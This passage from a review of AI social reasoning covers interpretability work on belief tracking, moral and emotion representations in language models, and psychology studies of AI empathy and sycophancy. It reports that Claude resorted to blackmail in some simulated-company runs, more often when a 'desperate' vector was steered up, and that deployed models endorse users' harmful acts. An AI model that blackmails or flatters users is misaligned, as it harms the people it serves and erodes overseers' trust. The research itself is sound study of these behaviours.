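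In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Bob believes a container holds, the answer is "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup, because he didn't see Carla fill the cup.

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the network finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Numbering.** It labels each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get the corresponding labels for second place.
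2. **Binding.** Among the activations for the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, next to the label for beer itself.
3. **Finding the right drink.** When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network brings their labels to the end of the prompt. These match the labels stored at "beer", and the network retrieves the label "first drink".
4. **Finding the word.** It uses "first drink" to locate the word "beer", retrieves it and outputs it.

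The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. The network leaves one copy of a label beside information that it may use later and carries another copy to the place where it will use that information. Attention, the part of the network that lets one token draw on earlier ones, then connects the two copies. It computes a matching score for each earlier token and takes most from the tokens with the highest scores. This suits a system that receives a story before the question, because it can label the story's contents instead of working out the answer to every question that might follow.

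The best evidence comes from an experiment on the final step. When the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains in the story above, the correct answer is "coffee". In another story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the correct answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the very end of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories tested, while copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer".

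Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but the hypothesis predicts it. At that depth, the copied activations hold only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. If the network had already retrieved the word "tea", the answer would have been "tea".

Other swaps located the earlier steps. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

| Activations the researchers replaced | New answer | Layers where this worked |
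|---|---|---|
| Those of the names and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | The other drink in the story | 20 to 34 |
| Those of the drinks | The other drink in the story | 33 to 38 |
| Those at the end of the prompt | The drink in the position that was correct in the other story | 34 to 52 |
| Those at the end of the prompt | The other story's drink | After 56 |

The experiment on names and containers required holding the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise, the swap changed both pieces of information being matched together, so they still matched and the answer mostly stayed the same. The hypothesis had also predicted this failure.

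### When one character can see another

Prakash and colleagues added the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to some of the stories. Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, so the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

They proposed that the network handles this with another lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, leaves one copy there and carries another forward to the question. To test this, they took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Replacing the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Replacing only those for the question and the end of the prompt worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only replacing both sets together changed the answer. This is what we would expect if the network were matching the two copies at that depth,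 since changing only one would break the match.

It is less certain what the network retrieves when the copies match. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably Carla's label, which would let the network get from a question about Bob's beliefs to Carla's drink. They call this speculation, because stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

### How far the result extends

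The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3-70B, the larger Llama-3.1-405B, and Qwen2.5-14B. These models answered 88% to 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on whether the story mentioned visibility. Most of the other models they tried did much worse, so the finding may not apply to models that struggle with these stories. The experiments also used only stories on which the model had answered correctly, so they reveal little about how models make mistakes.

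The stories were very simple, and the prompt helped the model by stating that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and that it should otherwise answer "unknown". With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none was reliable when some characters could see others.

The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs like Sally's. Each character fills a separate container and nobody changes its contents afterwards, so the right answer is always either what the container holds or "unknown". A model can answer correctly by keeping track of who is connected to which container. To judge Mara, it would also have to represent a false belief.

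Prakash and colleagues ran some interventions on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. They found similar labels and lookbacks at similar depths. But the network stored the labels in different parts of its activations, so a tool that reads them in the restaurant stories might fail on BigToM. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM doesn't allow all the controlled changes their own stories do.

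### Does belief reasoning have components of its own?

The labels and lookbacks would be just as useful for tracking which box holds which toy, a task that involves no minds. They therefore leave open whether a network has any components that specialise in other people's minds, and whether it uses them for more than one kind of social task.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for components that theory of mind shares with pragmatic language use, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, a listener must infer that "lovely weather" is ironic when said during a storm. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language test results did.

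The researchers then adapted a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 models stories that require reasoning about minds and similar stories that don't. One story in a pair is about Tom, whose keys move while he is out, and the other is about a printed bus schedule that goes out of date. Both stories involve something that no longer matches reality, but only Tom's involves a false belief. The researchers picked out the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and set their activations to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activations differed least.

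If theory of mind and pragmatics share components, zeroing the responsive units should harm both, and harm them more than zeroing the comparison units does. On average it did, but most of the harm also occurred when the researchers zeroed the comparison units. On the scale of their statistical model, zeroing the responsive units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than zeroing the comparison units did. It lowered pragmatics performance by 0.30, only 0.07 more.

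Tsvilodub and colleagues had made six predictions about these effects, and five held. The other was that zeroing the units would harm pragmatics more than general language ability. The estimate pointed that way but was too uncertain to rule out no difference, so the units might just support language in general. Zeroing them also harmed entity tracking (following which objects are where) about as much as it harmed theory of mind. The units that responded to stories about irony and deceit, which one might expect to matter most for pragmatics, didn't have the predicted effect.

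As the researchers say, the result is suggestive evidence of shared components, but those components may track information for general purposes. Setting hundreds of units to zero at once is also a crude intervention, because it doesn't isolate what each unit does. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend following up with more targeted methods, like those Prakash's team used.

### What the tests demand

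The tests may mostly require bookkeeping. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* investigates this from outside the network. A language model translates each story into a list of formal actions, such as "open" and "grab". A program with fixed rules then checks each action and works out the state of the world after it. The language model uses this checked record to answer the question. The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy changes as the program takes over more of the task.

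| Test | Chain of thought alone | With a list of formal actions | With the checked record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (one person's actions at home) | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FanToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 45.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

(For FanToM, the paper gives the checked record's accuracy as 78.5% in another place.)

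The paper concludes that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they read and keep records unreliably, and much less because they fail to reason about belief. This conclusion has some merit, but the record also lists which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. Working that out is a large part of taking someone's perspective, so the program had also done some of the theory-of-mind reasoning.

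The researchers inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips, though someone looking for chips would probably have taken them. Inverse planning makes this kind of inference from action to desire explicit, but the restaurant experiments don't examine it.

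### Reading and retraining beliefs, desires and intentions

Inferring what someone wants is of little use if the model doesn't act on the inference. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, describe a negotiation in which a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood and then offers water. They try to locate this kind of information in the network and make the model use it.

Li and colleagues ran two copies each of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One copy processed a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers inserted its activations from a given layer into the other copy, which had to identify what each negotiator believed, wanted or intended. Llama's accuracy on one negotiator's desires was 41% with activations from layer 2 but only 2% with those from layer 24. The researchers conclude that models encode theory of mind mainly in their early layers.

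A simpler explanation is that the early layers still contain most of the original text, and the other copy can compute the answer from it. Accuracy was already 37% at layer 0, before the network had done much processing. Later layers might contain the same information in a form that the other copy can't decode.

Li and colleagues then trained small sets of added parameters in the early layers, using dialogues with the correct mental states marked. Accuracy at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. Human judges scored Llama's negotiation replies from 0 to 1 for how well they reflected the other person's state of mind. The average score rose from 0.165 before training to 0.485 after it, but reached only 0.310 when the added parameters were trained throughout the network.

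So better representations of what people want can improve what a model says to them, and this may turn out to be the more useful finding. Li and colleagues call their method steering, but it is closer to ordinary training because it trained the models on labelled answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the models were using beforehand.

### Moral foundations

Studies of morality inside language models have mostly used probes and steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It examines whether models represent these concerns separately or only imitate moral language.

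For each foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios and calculated the direction that separated them from the others, as described for Mara. They did this in seven models from four families, each before and after fine-tuning. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions separated the posts to some extent in all seven models before fine-tuning, so the distinctions came from learning to predict text. Fine-tuning strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others. It strengthened the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

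The separation was often modest. A randomly chosen post about a foundation should score higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. The researchers report only that this happened more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% by chance. They also picked the best layer for each model and foundation, which makes the separation look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

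Steering had clearer effects. Yu and colleagues pushed the activations along each direction while the models answered a standard questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the strength of the push. They also broke the activations down into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at any time. In one model, care involved separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation worked at least as well as using the whole direction.

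These experiments are good evidence that the models have more than a single sense of "bad", but they don't show how a model reaches a verdict on a particular person. The fairness direction might respond to the missing lunch whether Mara took it knowingly or by mistake, because a foundation describes only the kind of wrong. The pushes also changed the models' answers about political ideology. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared underlying structure, since the shifts matched known links between people's moral and political views. It could also mean that the directions include more than the moral concerns they are named after.

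A more informative experiment, which none of these studies has run, would combine this approach with the one from the restaurant stories. Researchers could copy the representation of Mara's belief from the innocent version into the guilty one and check whether the model assigns less blame while still recognising that someone lost their lunch.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied emotion in a much more capable system, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the patterns that were also common in neutral text. This gave one direction, or "emotion vector",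 for each word.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors reflected more than vocabulary. They wrote messages that suggested an emotion without naming it, and measured the activations just before Claude's reply. A message from a user with no savings and an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector, and one from a user whose dog had died activated "sad". In another test, a user mentioned having taken some Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the dose. The activations changed with the dose. A list of emotional words couldn't explain this, because the danger of a dose depends on what the number means.

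To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Claude strongly preferred "be trusted with something important to someone" (2465) to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" (583). Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank lower (−0.74).

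The researchers then added a vector to the activations for half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen over another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the size of a vector's effect was strongly correlated (0.85) with its original correlation.

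This is good evidence that the vectors can change Claude's choices, but the added vectors were large, about half the size of a typical activation. The researchers also applied them to the words that described the activity. Adding the "hostile" vector to "format data into tables" might change what the activity seems to involve, and Claude might avoid it for that reason. The choices alone don't show whether this happened or whether something like Claude's own mood changed.

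Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on sycophancy, blackmail, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes the blackmail result. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the opposite.

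Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience.

### A user's emotion and the model's own

If the "angry" vector becomes active when Mara's colleague types his angry complaint, the network may be representing his anger, preparing an angry reply, or both. Cognitive empathy requires only the first. A novelist can similarly represent a character's fury in detail while feeling calm.

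The emotion vectors don't distinguish these possibilities very well. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and don't persistently follow any one person or Claude itself. The network can still track someone's emotion by using activations from earlier in the conversation, much as the models retrieved a drink in the restaurant stories.

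*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes a further result from the Anthropic study, that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other participant's. This is encouraging for cognitive empathy, because a model that confused the two would be a poor listener. The representations of the current speaker's emotion also overlap with those from third-person stories. Claude therefore seems to represent the emotion on its own side of the conversation partly as it would a fictional character's. That fits Sofroniew and colleagues' suggestion that a language model writes the assistant's part somewhat as an author writes a character.

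One of Sofroniew and colleagues' test messages comes from someone whose flat is being broken into and whose phone is nearly dead. To help, Claude needs to recognise that this person is afraid, but a panicky reply would make things worse. Carrying the user's fear into the reply would look more like emotional contagion than empathy. All twelve messages in the test, including this one, activated the "loving" vector just before Claude's reply. The researchers take this as consistent with a tendency to respond empathetically. A more direct test would change only the representation of the user's emotion. If Claude is responding to the user's fear, strengthening "afraid" in that representation should make its reply more reassuring and no more frightened.

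Having an emotion in the ordinary sense would require more than any of this, and many people would say it requires feeling something. Intervening on a model's activations cannot settle whether it feels anything, but researchers can study whether its internal states serve the same functions as emotions do in people.

### Do these states work like emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that Claude's states do only part of what emotions do. They argue that emotions both help someone interpret a situation, for instance as a threat, and reorganise how they deal with it. A frightened person's attention narrows, decisions speed up, and the body prepares to act. These changes last for a while and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross don't object that Claude lacks a body, and they don't require conscious feeling.

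Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for interpretation. Claude evaluates the context of a conversation and represents its emotional significance, which resembles appraisal in people. But they question the idea that each emotion has one consistent vector. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies haven't found a reliable pattern of activity for each emotion. They suspect that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words, which Claude could know without being in those emotional states.

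This objection is weaker than it looks. Averaging the activations from 1,200 stories about fear produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence doesn't imply that every instance of fear looks the same inside Claude. A system could also represent emotions more uniformly than the brain does and still use those representations in the same way. Goldenberg and Gross themselves allow that emotions needn't take any particular physical form, and even accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion.

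Goldenberg and Gross's point about reorganisation is more serious. They call the evidence mixed, although their reasons are almost entirely negative. The Anthropic study measured what Claude chose and wrote, and they argue that a vector affects this output in the same way as any other feature of the context. They say it doesn't narrow attention, speed up decisions or produce a sustained change in motivation, and that the network performs the same fixed sequence of operations regardless of the vector.

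The fixed sequence doesn't quite establish this. What each token draws from earlier tokens depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could in principle make the network concentrate on threatening parts of a conversation. Researchers could test this by strengthening the "afraid" vector. They could also check whether the model then writes less reasoning before it decides, which is the closest it comes to deciding faster. Persistence may be harder to find, since Sofroniew and colleagues saw no evidence that Claude maintains an emotional state in its activations. An emotion could still persist through the text if one desperate sentence made the next more likely to be desperate.

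For now, it seems safest to say that Claude represents emotions in a way that affects its behaviour. Whether this counts as "functional emotion" depends largely on how much reorganisation one requires. Either way, a representation that can more than triple the rate of blackmail needs monitoring.

### What finding a circuit leaves open

Researchers call the components that carry out a step, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Even for a well-tested circuit, the evidence is limited to the models and texts used in the tests. The lookback experiments cover three old models and a few story templates, and a newer model might track beliefs differently, especially if it reasons in writing first. Nobody has shown that the same circuit operates when a model reads a week of office messages and has to infer who saw the label on the noodles.

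A circuit may also be only part of the explanation. Swapping activations at the end of the prompt was enough to redirect the answer in all 80 pairs, but other parts of the network may contribute in ways those pairs didn't reveal. The account also starts fairly late, explaining how the network uses the fact that Bob can see Carla but little of how it gets that fact from an ordinary sentence.

Suppose researchers did find the complete circuit behind a model's verdict on Mara, and every intervention confirmed that it lowers the blame for anyone with a senior job title. They would fully understand this part of the model, but it would still be judging her for a bad reason. Experiments can establish that her job title changed the verdict, but it takes a moral argument to show that it shouldn't have. Accurate belief tracking can also be misused. Prakash and colleagues warn that theory of mind can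 serve deception and persuasion, and they hope that studying it inside models will make such uses easier to detect.

This evidence is also hard to use for transparency in practice. Outside researchers can only intervene on models whose parameters are public, which is why so much of this work uses Llama and Qwen. Claude's parameters are not public, so people outside Anthropic have to rely largely on the company's own account of Claude's emotion vectors. All of these studies also depend on matched texts that researchers prepared in advance. For the patient moved down a transplant list, someone would have to trace a single decision that no researcher had planned for, using records that were not written for an experiment.

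## How people rate, choose and use AI empathy

Someone who complains to a chatbot sees only its reply, not its activations, and the reply may or may not make them feel better. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people react to such replies. In most of them, people liked what the AI wrote, but in several, they liked it less when they believed an AI had written it.

### Choosing between a human and an AI

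Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people decide where their empathy came from. Their first study worked like this:

1. A participant read about a painful situation, such as arriving to visit your father and learning that he has died in his sleep, and imagined being in it.
2. She chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI".
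3. She read a reply from the source she had chosen. The labels were accurate. Five research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the others.
4. She rated the reply on a seven-point scale, for instance on how empathetic it was and whether it made her feel cared for.

Each participant did this 20 times. The second study repeated the procedure with students. The third used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for their quality, some written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own and chose either a human or the AI to reply to each. They then received replies to two of these experiences, one for which they had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI.

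| Study | Participants | How often they chose the human | How much higher they rated the AI's empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| 3. Better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 points |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 points |

(The figure for Study 1 combines six ratings, including feeling connected and comforted. In the other studies, the gaps for feeling heard were about the same as those for empathy.)

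Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox", because people tended to choose the source whose replies they rated lower. The preference was fairly mild, though. Participants chose the AI about four times in ten, perhaps partly out of curiosity, and in Studies 1 and 4 about a quarter chose it most of the time.

The AI's advantage also depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, each research assistant had to write 40 replies to imaginary people. When the human replies were better, the gap shrank from more than 0.8 points to about 0.2. The source of a reply explained about 22% of the variation within each person's ratings in Study 1, but only about 6%, by a similar measure, in Study 4. Every human responder was a stranger, and Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the AI would compare with a friend.

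Another difficulty with the ratings is that people rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone might pick the AI when she wants a careful, thorough answer and a human when she wants company, and then judge each by a different standard. Assigning the source at random avoids this problem.

### The same words with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), as Wenger and colleagues explain, participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and were randomly assigned a reply from either a person or an AI. Some replies were falsely labelled. Whether or not the label was accurate, participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply and less heard when the reply was labelled "AI".

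Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied between human and AI. A student project by Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes how the first study worked. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds. Half believed that another participant was writing to them, and half that an AI was generating a reply.

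The participants who thought a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations in the original study (725 participants) and 0.47 in Zhao's replication (272 participants), which used a different model. Both effects are modest. If you picked one rating at random from each group, the one for the supposedly human reply would be higher roughly 60% of the time.

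Rubin and colleagues also had the AI write replies that each emphasised one part of empathy. According to Harvard's summary, the human or AI label made almost no difference when a reply emphasised understanding, but it did when the reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This is reasonable, because people can check whether a reply has understood them, but they have to rely on what they know about the writer to judge feeling and concern.

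Even a suspicion of AI involvement can lower empathy ratings. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic. Zhao's much smaller replication didn't find a reliable effect of this kind. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "human + AI" as no more empathic than advice labelled "AI", and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled "human".

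Festor and colleagues, whose participants rated relationship advice, also varied the label but found no significant effect on any part of empathy. However, they used a strict threshold for significance, and average ratings were lower under the "AI" label in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The label's effect on overall quality would have passed the more usual threshold. The label probably had a small effect in this study too, but the wording of the advice had a larger one. GPT-4's advice scored 0.44 points higher than the human advice on quality.

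Another possible reason for the difference is that the people in Festor's study were reading advice meant for someone else. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also used outside readers in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. These readers preferred the AI's replies to those of crisis responders, and still rated them as more compassionate when they knew who had written each one. Whether the writer cares may matter less to a bystander than to the person in trouble. An experiment could test this by showing the same labelled reply to both.

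### Judging empathy from a transcript

Companies that want to monitor chatbots can't have experts read every conversation, so it would be useful if language models could judge empathy reliably. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this on 200 conversations in which one side shared a personal problem and a human offered support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rated the replies on 21 questions from four rating schemes.

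Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main analysis. The crowd workers were less reliable. Gemini also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd).

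The experts' own agreement varied a great deal from question to question:

| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply gave practical advice | 0.77 |
| Whether it explored the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Whether it encouraged the other person to say more | 0.69 |
| Whether it used paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

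Experts can agree on whether a reply contains a question or a piece of advice, because anyone can point to it in the text. They agree much less about whether a reply conveys understanding, the quality closest to cognitive empathy, so their ratings are a less consistent standard for testing a model on this judgement. Kumar and colleagues blame vague definitions for the disagreement, and also point out that raters have to guess when a rating depends on what the speaker intended.

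The researchers say they studied empathic communication, not empathy as a trait. One of their four sets of conversations shows the difference, because the partner sharing the problem wasn't human. The supporters' replies could still be warm, attentive and well phrased, and experts could score them, although there may have been no feelings to understand. Within those limits, a model that judges transcripts could be valuable, for example by checking far more conversations than people could read for replies that dismiss a user's feelings.

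### Feeling, cost and benefit

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether any of this amounts to empathy, partly because they are interested in different parts of it.

The philosophers Catrin Misselhorn and Gregory Currie argue that empathy, in the affective sense, needs shared feeling or emotional sensitivity. If they are right, readers' ratings could not show that a chatbot empathises. Finding emotion representations inside the network would not be enough either, unless those representations involved the right kind of feeling or sensitivity. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI systems have no emotional experience, and mention that some critics therefore consider AI expressions of empathy deceptive.

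Perry (2023) makes a different argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, mainly about empathic concern. Empathy takes effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to her. A friend who spends her lunch break listening to the colleague complain about his noodles gives up that time for him, whereas the chatbot would have answered anyone who typed the same words.

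Wenger and colleagues tested part of this by asking participants how much effort had gone into each reply. Replies that seemed more effortful also seemed more empathetic, as Perry would expect. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been estimating how much work such a reply would have taken a person.

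That result counts against the idea that people experience AI replies as effortless. It doesn't refute Perry, whose argument depends on how much effort the empathy actually takes. If anything, it gives people a reason to trust well-written sympathy less. A long, thoughtful message used to be decent evidence that someone had spent time on it, but it is weaker evidence now that a machine can produce one in seconds. This might explain why people in Rubin's studies rated human messages lower when they suspected AI had helped write them.

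Michael Inzlicht and colleagues defended AI empathy in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). As Wenger and colleagues summarise this position, whether the recipient feels cared for, comforted or validated may matter more than where the empathy comes from. An AI system also doesn't tire of other people's troubles, and it is available to people who have nobody to talk to. This argument is about the effect on the recipient rather than any part of the empathiser's empathy, so someone could accept it while agreeing with Misselhorn that the system feels nothing and with Perry that its attention takes little effort.

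Perry co-authored the label studies and Inzlicht the choice studies, and their findings are largely compatible. AI replies make people feel heard, but people would often still rather hear from a person, and they value a reply less if they think nobody is behind it. How much each of these facts matters is still in dispute, and more experiments of the same kind are unlikely to settle it.

But Inzlicht's side needs one more piece of evidence, because the ratings only record how people felt just after reading a reply. Feeling comforted may be most of what a good reply can achieve for someone who is grieving, but when someone is in the middle of a quarrel, what he does next also matters.

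### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people now talk to chatbots about their quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. The second figure comes from *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so it may not hold for people in relationships. Festor and colleagues cite a report that a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support. These figures don't show how often people do this or what advice they get.

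In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, "dangerously" so according to a BBC headline. Cheng and colleagues looked for sycophancy in 11 models in ordinary use, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They calculated the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a side.

They report that the models did this "49% more often" than people. The figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of their results for three sets of messages:

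- **General requests for advice.** The models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people, who did so 39% of the time.
- **Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole.** The models sided with the user in 51% of cases in which the forum had voted that the user was in the wrong.
- **Statements about harmful acts,** such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The human rate of excusing the Reddit posters was zero only because the researchers had picked posts where the verdict went against the poster. A new group of people would probably have excused a few of them. Cheng and colleagues say that their finding holds when they use paid online raters as the baseline instead. The models they tested are no longer current, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

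The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two studies, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to. The table compares ratings on seven-point scales from people who got sycophantic replies with ratings from those who didn't.

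| Study | Participants | Felt more "in the right" by | Were less willing to repair the relationship by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a. Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| 2b. Imagined conflict, with a "human" or "AI" label | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| 3. Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of them apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

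People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues worry about the incentives this creates. Developers train models partly on users' immediate satisfaction, so if users prefer sycophantic replies, training will tend to produce more of them.

In Study 2b, participants rated a reply as lower in quality and less trustworthy when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But a sycophantic reply made them feel in the right, and less inclined to make amends, to about the same extent with or without that label. So telling users that they are talking to an AI may lower their opinion of its advice without reducing the effect of sycophantic replies on them.

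The tone of the reply made no significant difference to these judgements either. In Study 2a, neutral, machine-like endorsement had about the same effect as warm endorsement. This suggests that the harm comes from telling people they were right, and that a chatbot can be friendly without doing so.

Every participant in these experiments got either endorsement or criticism. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the gap arose because endorsement made people less willing to apologise and how much because criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say that they tried neutral replies, but that readers often took them as approval. The studies also measured intentions after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng as worrying that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. That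 concern is reasonable, but testing it would take a much longer study.

### The person who isn't in the conversation

In the live-chat study, the researchers and the model had only the participants' own accounts of their conflicts, so there was no way to tell who was at fault. Some participants may have been treated badly and had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical model was pushing them in the wrong direction.

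A good adviser in this position would consider the absent person. If the colleague plans to tell the whole office that Mara is a thief, an adviser could soothe him by agreeing that people deserve to know, and could describe his state of mind accurately, without ever raising the possibility that Mara made an honest mistake.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. They suggest this may be why users became less willing to make amends. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", even when the models had only echoed the participant's view. The models also had a stronger influence on people who considered them more objective.

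This is why a high rating for empathy is poor evidence of social reasoning. The colleague's rating is some evidence of whether the AI understood *him*, although a reply general enough to suit almost anyone might also satisfy him. In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, the replies were written before the participants arrived, and people still said they felt cared for. The colleague's rating is very weak evidence of whether the AI understood Mara, because he doesn't know what she believed either and may prefer not to find out. Ratings measure how people respond to a reply, and they can respond well because it ignores someone else in the situation.

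A more direct test would collect both sides of real conflicts. Researchers could give a model the colleague's account in one conversation and Mara's in another, and ask each time what the other person probably believed and wanted. They could then check its answers against what that person had said. A model that sided with each user might please both of them, but its two accounts of the lunch would contradict each other.

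## What an account of social reasoning would have to show

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant to handle complaints. The assistant recommends a reprimand for Mara, and she asks why. People disagree about what a transparent answer must contain. Some think it only has to give reasons that would justify the reprimand. Others think it has to identify what actually led the assistant to recommend it. A third view is that the depth of the answer should depend on how much the system can do and whom it affects.

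### Reasons that would justify the verdict

Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, defend a justification standard, which asks only for reasons that meet public moral and legal norms. They propose adding a separate component, an "ethico-legal governor", to an opaque system. For Mara, it would work roughly like this:

1. The opaque system proposes a reprimand.
2. The governor searches a set of formally written norms for an argument that would justify the reprimand.
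3. If it finds one, it offers that argument as the explanation. If it doesn't, it can block the proposal.

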